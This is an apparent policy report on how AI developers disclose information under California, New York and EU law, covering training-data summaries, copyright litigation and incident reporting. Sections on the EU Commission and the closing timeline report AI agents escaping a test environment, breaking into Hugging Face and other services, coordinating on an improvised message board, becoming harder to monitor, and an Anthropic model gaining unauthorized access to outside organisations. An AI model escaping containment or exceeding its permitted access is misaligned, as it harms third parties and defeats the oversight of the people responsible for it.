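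Companies have occasionally volunteered information of this kind. Anthropic has said that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported becoming four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool to monitor and debug a training run. Both statements also make the products look good. Figures on how little human review the models get would be less flattering, and rivals could use them to learn how a company organizes its research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details. That seems sensible, but it depends on regulators asking for those details.

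OpenAI's framework is unclear even about what it covers. Under it, the company assesses released models, and "in some cases" internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The framework doesn't specify which cases.

### Could Congress replace the state laws?

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has not removed these laws so far. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. In August 2026, KPMG still considered it unclear whether the government would challenge any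 of the three laws.

In March 2026, the White House recommended a light federal law that would override state laws. Its position shifted a little after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws. CSIS reports that officials considered requiring a government review before companies release their most capable models, but the June executive order only set up a voluntary system. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed to let a federal center test models before release. The tests give the government information that the public doesn't get, and the companies can presumably stop participating.

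The most developed proposal that summer was the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. By early December, Congress had passed no law aimed specifically at frontier developers.

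The effect of a federal law on disclosure would depend on what replaced the state duties. California, New York and Illinois let their agencies accept federal incident reporting in place of state reporting, provided the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. A law that overrode the states without matching their requirements would make the frameworks voluntary again. Most of the leading developers would probably keep publishing something, as they did before 2026, but they could stop sending California its confidential reports, and the public might not notice.

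## What does European Union law make developers disclose, and to whom?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document much of what the leading ones no longer publish, such as a model's size and how much computing power went into training it. Most of this information goes to regulators or business customers, and the public sees little of it. The Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

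### What does the Act require?

The main provision, *Article 53* (European Commission, online text), requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation.

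| Audience | What it receives | When | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation, including design, size, training data, computing power and test results | On request | All, except some open-source models |
| AI Office | Reports of serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay" | Models with systemic risk |
| Companies that build on the model | Its capabilities and limits, and how to integrate it | When they intend to use it | All, except some open-source models |
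| The public | A summary of the training content | By release | All |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request documentation that covers most of what is missing from recent system cards. For example, the law firm Taylor Wessing lists a model's architecture and number of parameters among the required contents, and OpenAI has published neither for its main models since GPT-4. But a company only has to keep this documentation up to date in its own files until an authority asks for it.

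Developers must give business customers enough information to understand the model and meet the customers' own legal duties, but can still protect trade secrets. This gives a small company a right to some of the information that a large bank could already negotiate for. A customer who thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain to the European Commission.

Open-source developers don't have to provide the first two kinds of document if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. In effect, they disclose to the public instead of the authorities. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

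For those models, developers must also test for dangerous behavior, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't require them to publish the test results, but because they must run tests, having run none is no longer an innocent explanation for silence.

### How does the code of practice work?

The Act's duties are general, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and warned that other companies might receive more requests for information.

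The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, on which a developer records facts such as the model's size, training process, data and energy use. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. Customers should normally get the items meant for them within 14 days of asking. The code also encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information, but doesn't require them to.

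The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, like the ones companies promised in Seoul, and a separate report on each model. In the model report, the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, describes how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models. The signatory normally gives the AI Office the model report by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires.

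The public is entitled to much less. Signatories agree to publish summaries of the framework and model reports only if, and as far as, needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

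### Who signed, and who refused?

About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Google signed the whole code but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and offering models in Europe.

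Meta's objection is hard to assess in general because the code is more specific than the Act almost everywhere. For instance, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code specifies the number of days. A company could reasonably see that as a clarification or a new burden.

Meta and xAI still had to keep technical documentation after refusing to sign. The main effect of refusing was that they had to work out for themselves what would satisfy the AI Office. A signature also doesn't show that a company is open with the public, since a signatory can comply fully with the transparency chapter without publishing a completed form.

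### What has the Commission done to enforce the Act?

For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. *Article 101* also allows the European Commission to fine a company for failing to provide information properly.

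Lawmakers had amended the Act a few days before these powers began. The amendment postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, didn't name the companies, but said some developers had received no request because the Commission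 was already in close contact with them.

The AI Office's first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI were "simple" requests, the mildest kind. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the channels that the AI Office has also opened for whistleblowers and complaints.

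The Commission then turned to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and to an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If the report is right, the regulator has already obtained more through the threat of enforcement than the companies first offered.

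*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had disclosed in Astra's system card. By early December the Commission had neither announced fines under these rules nor ordered any company to withdraw a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesman warned in September that the Commission could order a withdrawal in extreme cases.

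### Which incidents do companies have to report?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack, but not of an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September, saying OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the more serious allegation.

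Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI also didn't notify the office when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum. The article suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Act's definition leaves room for a narrow reading because it depends on actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of infrastructure. A company whose agents tried to break into a system and failed could argue that nothing reportable had happened.

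The bigger dispute is about when the Act starts to apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this puts incidents during testing out of the Commission's reach. But Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports the opposite view. It requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use. It would be odd to require this and then exempt everything that goes wrong during development.

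Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This gap is serious if the most dangerous behavior appears in unreleased models. A court may have to decide which incidents companies must report. Until then, cautious companies will report more than confident ones, so the number of reports a company files will be a poor measure of how many incidents it has had.

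### Has the Act changed what companies publish?

The clearest sign of the Act's influence on a public document is OpenAI's treatment of manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly for the European code. The code names manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. California's SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, so it can't explain the addition, and OpenAI's own priorities don't explain it well either. However, OpenAI published little detail on the subject.

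The two laws' effects are harder to separate in the rest of that document and in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, because each document covers both laws. The companies would probably have published something similar under either law alone.

OpenAI's report to the AI Office on the Hugging Face hack may be another effect. California's law arguably didn't require a report. But OpenAI had also disclosed the hack to the public, so telling a regulator revealed little more. In September, shortly after the RubyGems revelations, OpenAI published further cases of unexpected behavior by its models and announced a new internal process for reporting incidents faster. It was under pressure from journalists, its own industry and the Commission, which had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously.

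The law's largest likely effect is hidden from the public, because Article 53 requires the authorities to keep the documents they receive confidential. Companies may have written hundreds of pages that they would never have written otherwise, and discovered problems by doing so, or they may have copied their system cards into a form.

There is also little evidence that the Act has kept models out of Europe. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. But its main concern at the time was whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' data, and the AI Act's duties for these models had not yet taken effect.

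Models missing from the EU more recently can be absent for reasons that originate outside Europe. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who weren't US citizens. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, which made absences harder to track. A developer could be delaying a European release to finish its paperwork, but an outsider couldn't distinguish this from a commercial decision without seeing the company's internal plans.

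### Should the reports be public?

The best argument for confidential reporting is that companies will tell a regulator things they would not tell their rivals. Anthropic, for example, was franker about its research speed-up in the private version of its August risk report. Charnock and colleagues add that publishing some facts could do harm. If a developer revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to automated research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same.

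But companies may not be frank with a regulator that can fine them. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove the risk that the regulator will dislike what it reads. The Act lets the Commission fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, but this helps only if the AI Office can detect them. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

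Publication lets other people do some of this checking. Outside researchers, for example, brought the RubyGems incident to light, and OpenAI never filed a formal report. Regulators can also learn what to ask about from published findings, as may have happened with OpenAI's admission about Astra.

The public also needs some way to check the regulator. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement. The critics might be right, or the AI Office might be getting a lot of useful information from companies in private. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing how many reports the office has received, how many it has questioned and what companies changed as a result.

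The AI Office could publish those figures without revealing trade secrets. California's planned yearly report on incidents could be a model. The AI Office could also release some documents after a delay.

The most promising way to disclose a model's details is to give the AI Office a full report and publish a summary of it. A company is less likely to publish a misleading summary if it knows that an official who can fine it will read both versions. The code already provides for both documents, but it requires publication only if "necessary", which gives companies too much room to decide that the public doesn't need a summary. The AI Office would also have to compare the two versions and object publicly when a summary gave the wrong impression, as METR did with Anthropic's.

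## Why is training data so rarely disclosed, and have lawsuits or laws changed that?

The only document that the AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose AI models to publish is a summary of its training data. Companies have been especially quiet about this subject, mainly because copyright owners may sue over what a company copied and rivals may learn where to find good data.

### How a named source can lead to a lawsuit

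US courts can award copyright owners between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proof of a loss. Developers train language models on millions of works, so a company that names a collection of books it used may give thousands of authors the first fact they need for a claim, which is that their work was used.

A company that names its training datasets is easier to sue than one that writes only "public data". OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 without explaining what they contained. When the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in June 2023, they argued from the size of Books2 that it must have come from a "shadow library", a website that offers pirated books. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model was more specific and named Books3, a collection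 of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors cited this when they sued Meta that July. Authors later sued Nvidia, Databricks and Apple over models whose documentation named datasets that included Books3.

### Fear of lawsuits or fear of rivals?

The dates don't show which reason matters more. OpenAI stopped describing its data in March 2023, three months before the novelists sued but four months after a group of programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub over the coding assistant Copilot. The Llama 2 paper describes the model's training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta published the paper eleven days after Silverman sued, so it had probably written most of the text before then.

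Sutskever gave competition as OpenAI's main reason for not disclosing its training data, but when *The Verge* asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material, he didn't reply.

Meta's internal documents are better evidence. In messages made public through the authors' lawsuit and reported by *TechCrunch* in February 2025, a product director listed ways to reduce the legal risk of training on Library Genesis, a large shadow library. One was not to disclose that Meta had used it. Meta also asked the court to keep some of this material secret. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity", not to protect information that competitors could use.

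What Meta later published also suggests that it worried more about copyright claims than about rivals. For Llama 3.1, it disclosed how much of the data was general knowledge, mathematics, code and so on, which would help a rival design its own mix. It left out the names of the sources, which would help copyright owners more than rivals.

Trade secrecy can be a real reason not to disclose training data. A developer that has found an unusual source of good data, or a better way to clean it, has a commercial interest in keeping that secret. Fear of lawsuits is a more convincing explanation for hiding well-known sources, especially pirated ones that rivals also use.

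### What the authors' suit against Anthropic revealed

Lawsuits discourage companies from volunteering information about their training data, but they can also force companies to disclose it. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Their complaint quoted a 2021 research paper in which Anthropic described using the Pile, a public dataset that included Books3. Discovery then uncovered much larger collections that Anthropic had never mentioned.

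| Stage | What came out | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, August 2024 | The allegation that Anthropic had used Books3 | The public |
| Discovery | Internal messages, download records and details of training data | Mostly the lawyers |
| Ruling, June 2025 | The scale of the downloads, and a program to buy and scan books | The public |
| Settlement, September 2025 | A list of about 482,000 books | The public |
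| Unsealed filings, January 2026 | Internal plans for the scanning program | The public |

In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis in 2021 and two million from another pirate library in 2022. It later hired a former head of Google's book-scanning partnerships to obtain "all the books in the world". Anthropic spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

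Alsup ruled that fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, covered training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, but not keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic therefore faced a trial over the pirated copies, with possible damages in the tens of billions of dollars. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). Wan and colleagues cite the case as an example of how copyright litigation is changing the market for data.

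The list of books is far more detailed than any frontier developer's voluntary disclosure, because authors needed to find out whether they could claim. But it includes only books that Anthropic downloaded and that met the conditions for payment, and it doesn't show which of them Anthropic used to train any particular model. Anthropic had given the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used to train various models, then took it back. The two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled.

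The settlement also prevented a trial due to start in December 2025, where witnesses might have explained in open court who approved the downloads and what Anthropic did with the files. A jury would have decided whether the infringement was willful, and an appeals court might have reviewed Alsup's reasoning on fair use. Some information still came out after the settlement. In January 2026, *The Washington Post* reported on newly unsealed documents in which Anthropic called the scanning effort Project Panama and wrote that it didn't want the work to become known. Alsup had found buying and scanning the books lawful, so Anthropic evidently wanted to keep some of its lawful work secret as well as its piracy.

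Much of what lawyers learn in these cases never reaches the public. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) find that claims of trade secrecy, contractual obligations and users' privacy increasingly restrict access to AI systems in lawsuits, and that even when a court grants access, the information is difficult to turn into usable evidence. In the novelists' case against OpenAI, the parties agreed that the novelists' lawyers could inspect training data only on a secure computer without an internet connection.

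### Would a clear ruling on fair use make companies more open?

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria ruled for Meta in Silverman's case, but mainly because the authors hadn't produced enough evidence that the copying hurt the market for their books. He thought training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many other cases. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that thirteen authors suing Meta asked for permission to appeal in 2026, citing divergent rulings on the question.

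The Rio Times reports that a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether companies can legally train generative AI on copyrighted work is still an open question. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were also pending in November, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026).

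This uncertainty gives companies a reason not to disclose their training data. Under Alsup's approach, a company that bought its books could safely say so, but under Chhabria's it might still be liable if its model flooded the market with competing books. If the appeals courts adopt Alsup's approach, companies that acquired their data lawfully will have less to lose by describing it, and readers will have more reason to suspect companies that stay silent. But a company that used pirated books would have even more reason to hide that.

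OpenAI also urged California lawmakers in December 2025 not to make developers tell copyright owners whether their works were in a training dataset, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Its copyright policy counsel argued that AI companies were working with copyright owners more, and cited OpenAI's contracts with news organizations. Those contracts help the owners that OpenAI chooses to pay, but an author without one would still have to sue to find out whether their work was used.

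### What do California and the EU require?

California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have offered to Californians since 2022. The summary must cover at least 12 topics. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, though it exempts some security, aircraft and national defense systems.

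The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025.

| | California's AB 2013 | The EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The sources or owners of datasets | The main public datasets by name, and the web domains that supplied the most content |
| Size | Number of data points; ranges allowed | A broad range for each type of content |
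| Copyright | Whether the data includes protected works | How the company respects owners' requests not to use their work |
| Licensed data | Whether the company bought or licensed any | Whether the company licensed any |
| Processing | Whether and why it cleaned the data | How it removed illegal content |
| Penalty | None in the law itself | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

The two laws differ most in what they require companies to disclose about scraped websites. The template calls for most companies to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. An illustrator could check whether the site that hosts her portfolio is on the list. California's law doesn't clearly require anything so specific. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a summary there might give her a source and a collection period to investigate,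 but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Neither law guarantees that she can find out whether a particular drawing was used.

Popular AI notes that California would probably have to enforce AB 2013 through its general law against unfair competition. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

### How specific are the summaries?

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and synthetic data. It gives the scale as "trillions of tokens". According to Popular AI, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to around 2018.

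OpenAI had already named the first three kinds of source voluntarily, in nearly the same words, in its December 2025 system card. The law therefore led the company to disclose little new information about sources, though it did require a public answer on other topics. The law may also explain why OpenAI's later system cards describe the data more briefly, since the longer description now has its own page.

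Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which could describe almost any developer's data. When asked how its datasets serve the system's purpose, the company cited its mission to "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". It gave more detail about its proprietary data, which included data it had commissioned and "synthetic distilled data", apparently text generated by other models.

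Anthropic's summary is more structured than OpenAI's, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both stopped well short of describing individual datasets. A blog post, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, reports that an AI-text detector labeled Anthropic's document entirely AI-generated, though an AI-written summary could still be accurate. The post also notes that the file's title still included "[DRAFT] ACP". The blogger guesses that "ACP" stands for a software protocol, but lawyers often use it for "attorney-client privileged". The leftover title suggests that Anthropic treated the document as a legal chore.

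Other developers may copy these early summaries. Goodwin, a law firm, observed that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what the leading companies would publish, and would probably base their own summaries on it. If California doesn't object, vague answers could become the accepted way to comply.

OpenAI's European summaries of training content provide some evidence that penalties matter. The AI Act requires a summary by the time a model is released. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card on 23 April 2026, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before that model came out. The duty was the same for both models, so the threat of a fine is a plausible reason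 for the better timing. But this is only one company, and it may simply have needed time to fill in the template the first time.

The Astra summary also applies its description of data types and quantities to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so readers may learn little about what OpenAI adds in later updates. California's law, by contrast, requires documentation before each substantial modification.

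### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published a short disclosure the next day, naming broad groups of sources, and maintained that this revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would demand more.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims as trade secrets where its training data comes from, how much it has, and how it cleans and refines the data. A rival that learned the sources could acquire any it lacked. xAI gives the example of a legal AI model. Most developers might use courts' own websites, but a developer that also used Justia, a free legal database, might get better results. On this view, forcing a company to publish such details is like taking its property without paying for it.

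xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by making it say things it would rather not, and that the law is too vague. A developer can't tell, for example, whether it may give its source as "the Internet" or must name the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The company argues that the information would help only competitors, because consumers care about how well a model works and not about what went into it.

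On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data transparency law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI had also conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

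xAI is in an awkward position here, because it has to describe a secret in some detail to prove that it has one. It could file the details under seal. It also cites the court order protecting OpenAI's training data in the novelists' case as proof that such information is secret. This is weak support, since courts often restrict access to documents during a lawsuit without deciding whether each one is a trade secret. The European template could weaken the claim further, because a fact that xAI publishes in Europe is no longer secret in California.

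The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. Its outcome depends on how strictly a court examines the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would need a compelling reason and a closely tailored law.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal applied, it needs a substantial interest and a law no broader than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, for factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, it mainly has to show that the disclosure serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome.

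Bernal chose the middle test because he considered the summaries commercial speech, which informs people about something they might buy. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its complaint.

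xAI appealed. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting the state, compares them to an ingredient label. It argues that artists care whether developers paid for their data, and parents whether a chatbot's training data contained images of child abuse. The second concern isn't hypothetical. In 2023 Stanford researchers found such images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, and they could look because the dataset was public. A summary as vague as OpenAI's or Inflection's wouldn't have let them do that, so the example supports a more demanding law better than it supports this one.

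The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and, according to Popular AI, hadn't ruled ten days later. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

The ruling could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad decision for strict scrutiny could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A decision based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that laws providing accurate information about products should instead face a relaxed test because they help people make informed decisions.

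### What does IBM's example prove?

IBM is the only company in the 2025 transparency index that gave outside researchers enough detail to reproduce its training data. It also lets outsiders such as auditors see the data, according to Stanford HAI. A company can therefore describe its data thoroughly and still sell models.

The leading developers might lose more than IBM by doing the same. Documenting its data helps IBM's sales because its business customers don't want to be drawn into a copyright dispute. Rivals would also gain less by copying IBM's cheaper models than by copying those of the leading developers.

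Having business customers isn't enough to make a company disclose its training data. AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon also sell mainly to businesses, but none gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data. Customers may accept a legal promise instead. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have each offered to cover the costs of certain customers who are sued by a copyright owner, which works like the warranties that Grossman recommended. A bank with such a promise has less reason to ask what is in the data, but the promise doesn't help an author find out whether a company copied her book.

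How a company obtained its data probably also affects how much it discloses. A company assembling a new dataset can keep records, buy licenses and avoid pirated sources, which makes describing the dataset less risky. Disclosure can't undo past training on pirated books, and it may get the company sued. Such a company might prefer giving an auditor access, because the auditor could confirm how it obtains data now without publishing a list of sources. But copyright owners would be right to object if the auditor had to keep past infringements secret.

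## Do lawsuits and investigations make companies say more or less?

Copyright suits gave AI developers a reason to hide where their training data came from, and then forced some of them to reveal it. Lawsuits and investigations over safety also create pressure both to disclose information and to withhold it.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model damaged another company's systems during a test. If the developer keeps quiet and someone else finds out, regulators can accuse it of concealment as well as carelessness. Publishing early avoids the accusation of concealment, but it also gives anyone who sues a list of dates, failures and admissions, and can make the developer's earlier safety assurances look false.

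Public statements are especially useful to plaintiffs at the start of a case, before discovery gives them access to internal documents. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it linked to ChatGPT, the Attorney General claimed personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. The state made its other allegations "upon information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but can't yet vouch for them.

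The prospect of legal discovery can also discourage employees from writing things down. In 2008, while Google was facing lawsuits and investigations, a company memo told staff to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects, and Google set internal chats to delete themselves by default. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". This is unusually direct evidence that legal risk can lead a developer to keep fewer records, although the case did not concern AI safety. If a safety team discussed alarming test results only in meetings, both courts and outside evaluators would have fewer records to examine.

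### What does research on shareholder lawsuits show?

Nobody seems to have measured how lawsuits and investigations affect what AI developers disclose. The closest evidence comes from publicly traded companies, whose investors can sue if managers mislead them.

In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), the accounting scholar Douglas Skinner studied earnings news from 93 Nasdaq companies between 1981 and 1990. When a company's quarterly earnings were a big disappointment, it had warned investors about 25% of the time, compared with less than 10% for other quarters. Skinner argued that a warning makes a lawsuit less costly, because shareholders can't easily accuse managers of withholding the news and fewer people buy shares at an inflated price. But the threat of a lawsuit didn't lead to a warning before most big disappointments, and managers who did warn investors might also have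 done so to keep their trust.

In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies sued in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. They found no sign that the companies responded by disclosing more or better information, and consistent evidence that they disclosed less. Managers apparently learned to avoid statements that could get them sued again. However, companies that get sued are often in trouble, and their managers may be reluctant to make forecasts anyway.

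Changes in the law provide better evidence, because they affect healthy and troubled companies alike. Three studies used them:

- Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied a 1995 law that protected companies from liability for many forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Among 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies, more issued forecasts afterwards, and they issued them more often.
- Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) studied laws in 23 states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf, usually for mismanagement. Companies in those states then issued more forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results.
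- Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied three legal events that made class actions easier or harder. Companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit fell and more when it rose, and most of the change was in forecasts of bad news.

The lawsuits in these studies were about different things, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In a typical class action, investors complain that a company hid bad news, so disclosing the news early is a good defense. In a mismanagement suit, the same disclosure could help prove that the directors did a bad job. Companies probably disclose more when they can be sued for hiding a problem and less when they can be sued for the problem itself. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly.

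A state can sue an AI developer both for creating a danger and for misleading the public about it.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face hack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Information about the hack came out over several months.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
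|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated on an improvised message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI had missed warning signs, and about 700 agents had joined the attack |
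| September | Outside researchers and Reuters | OpenAI's agents had been involved in other incidents in May |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times |

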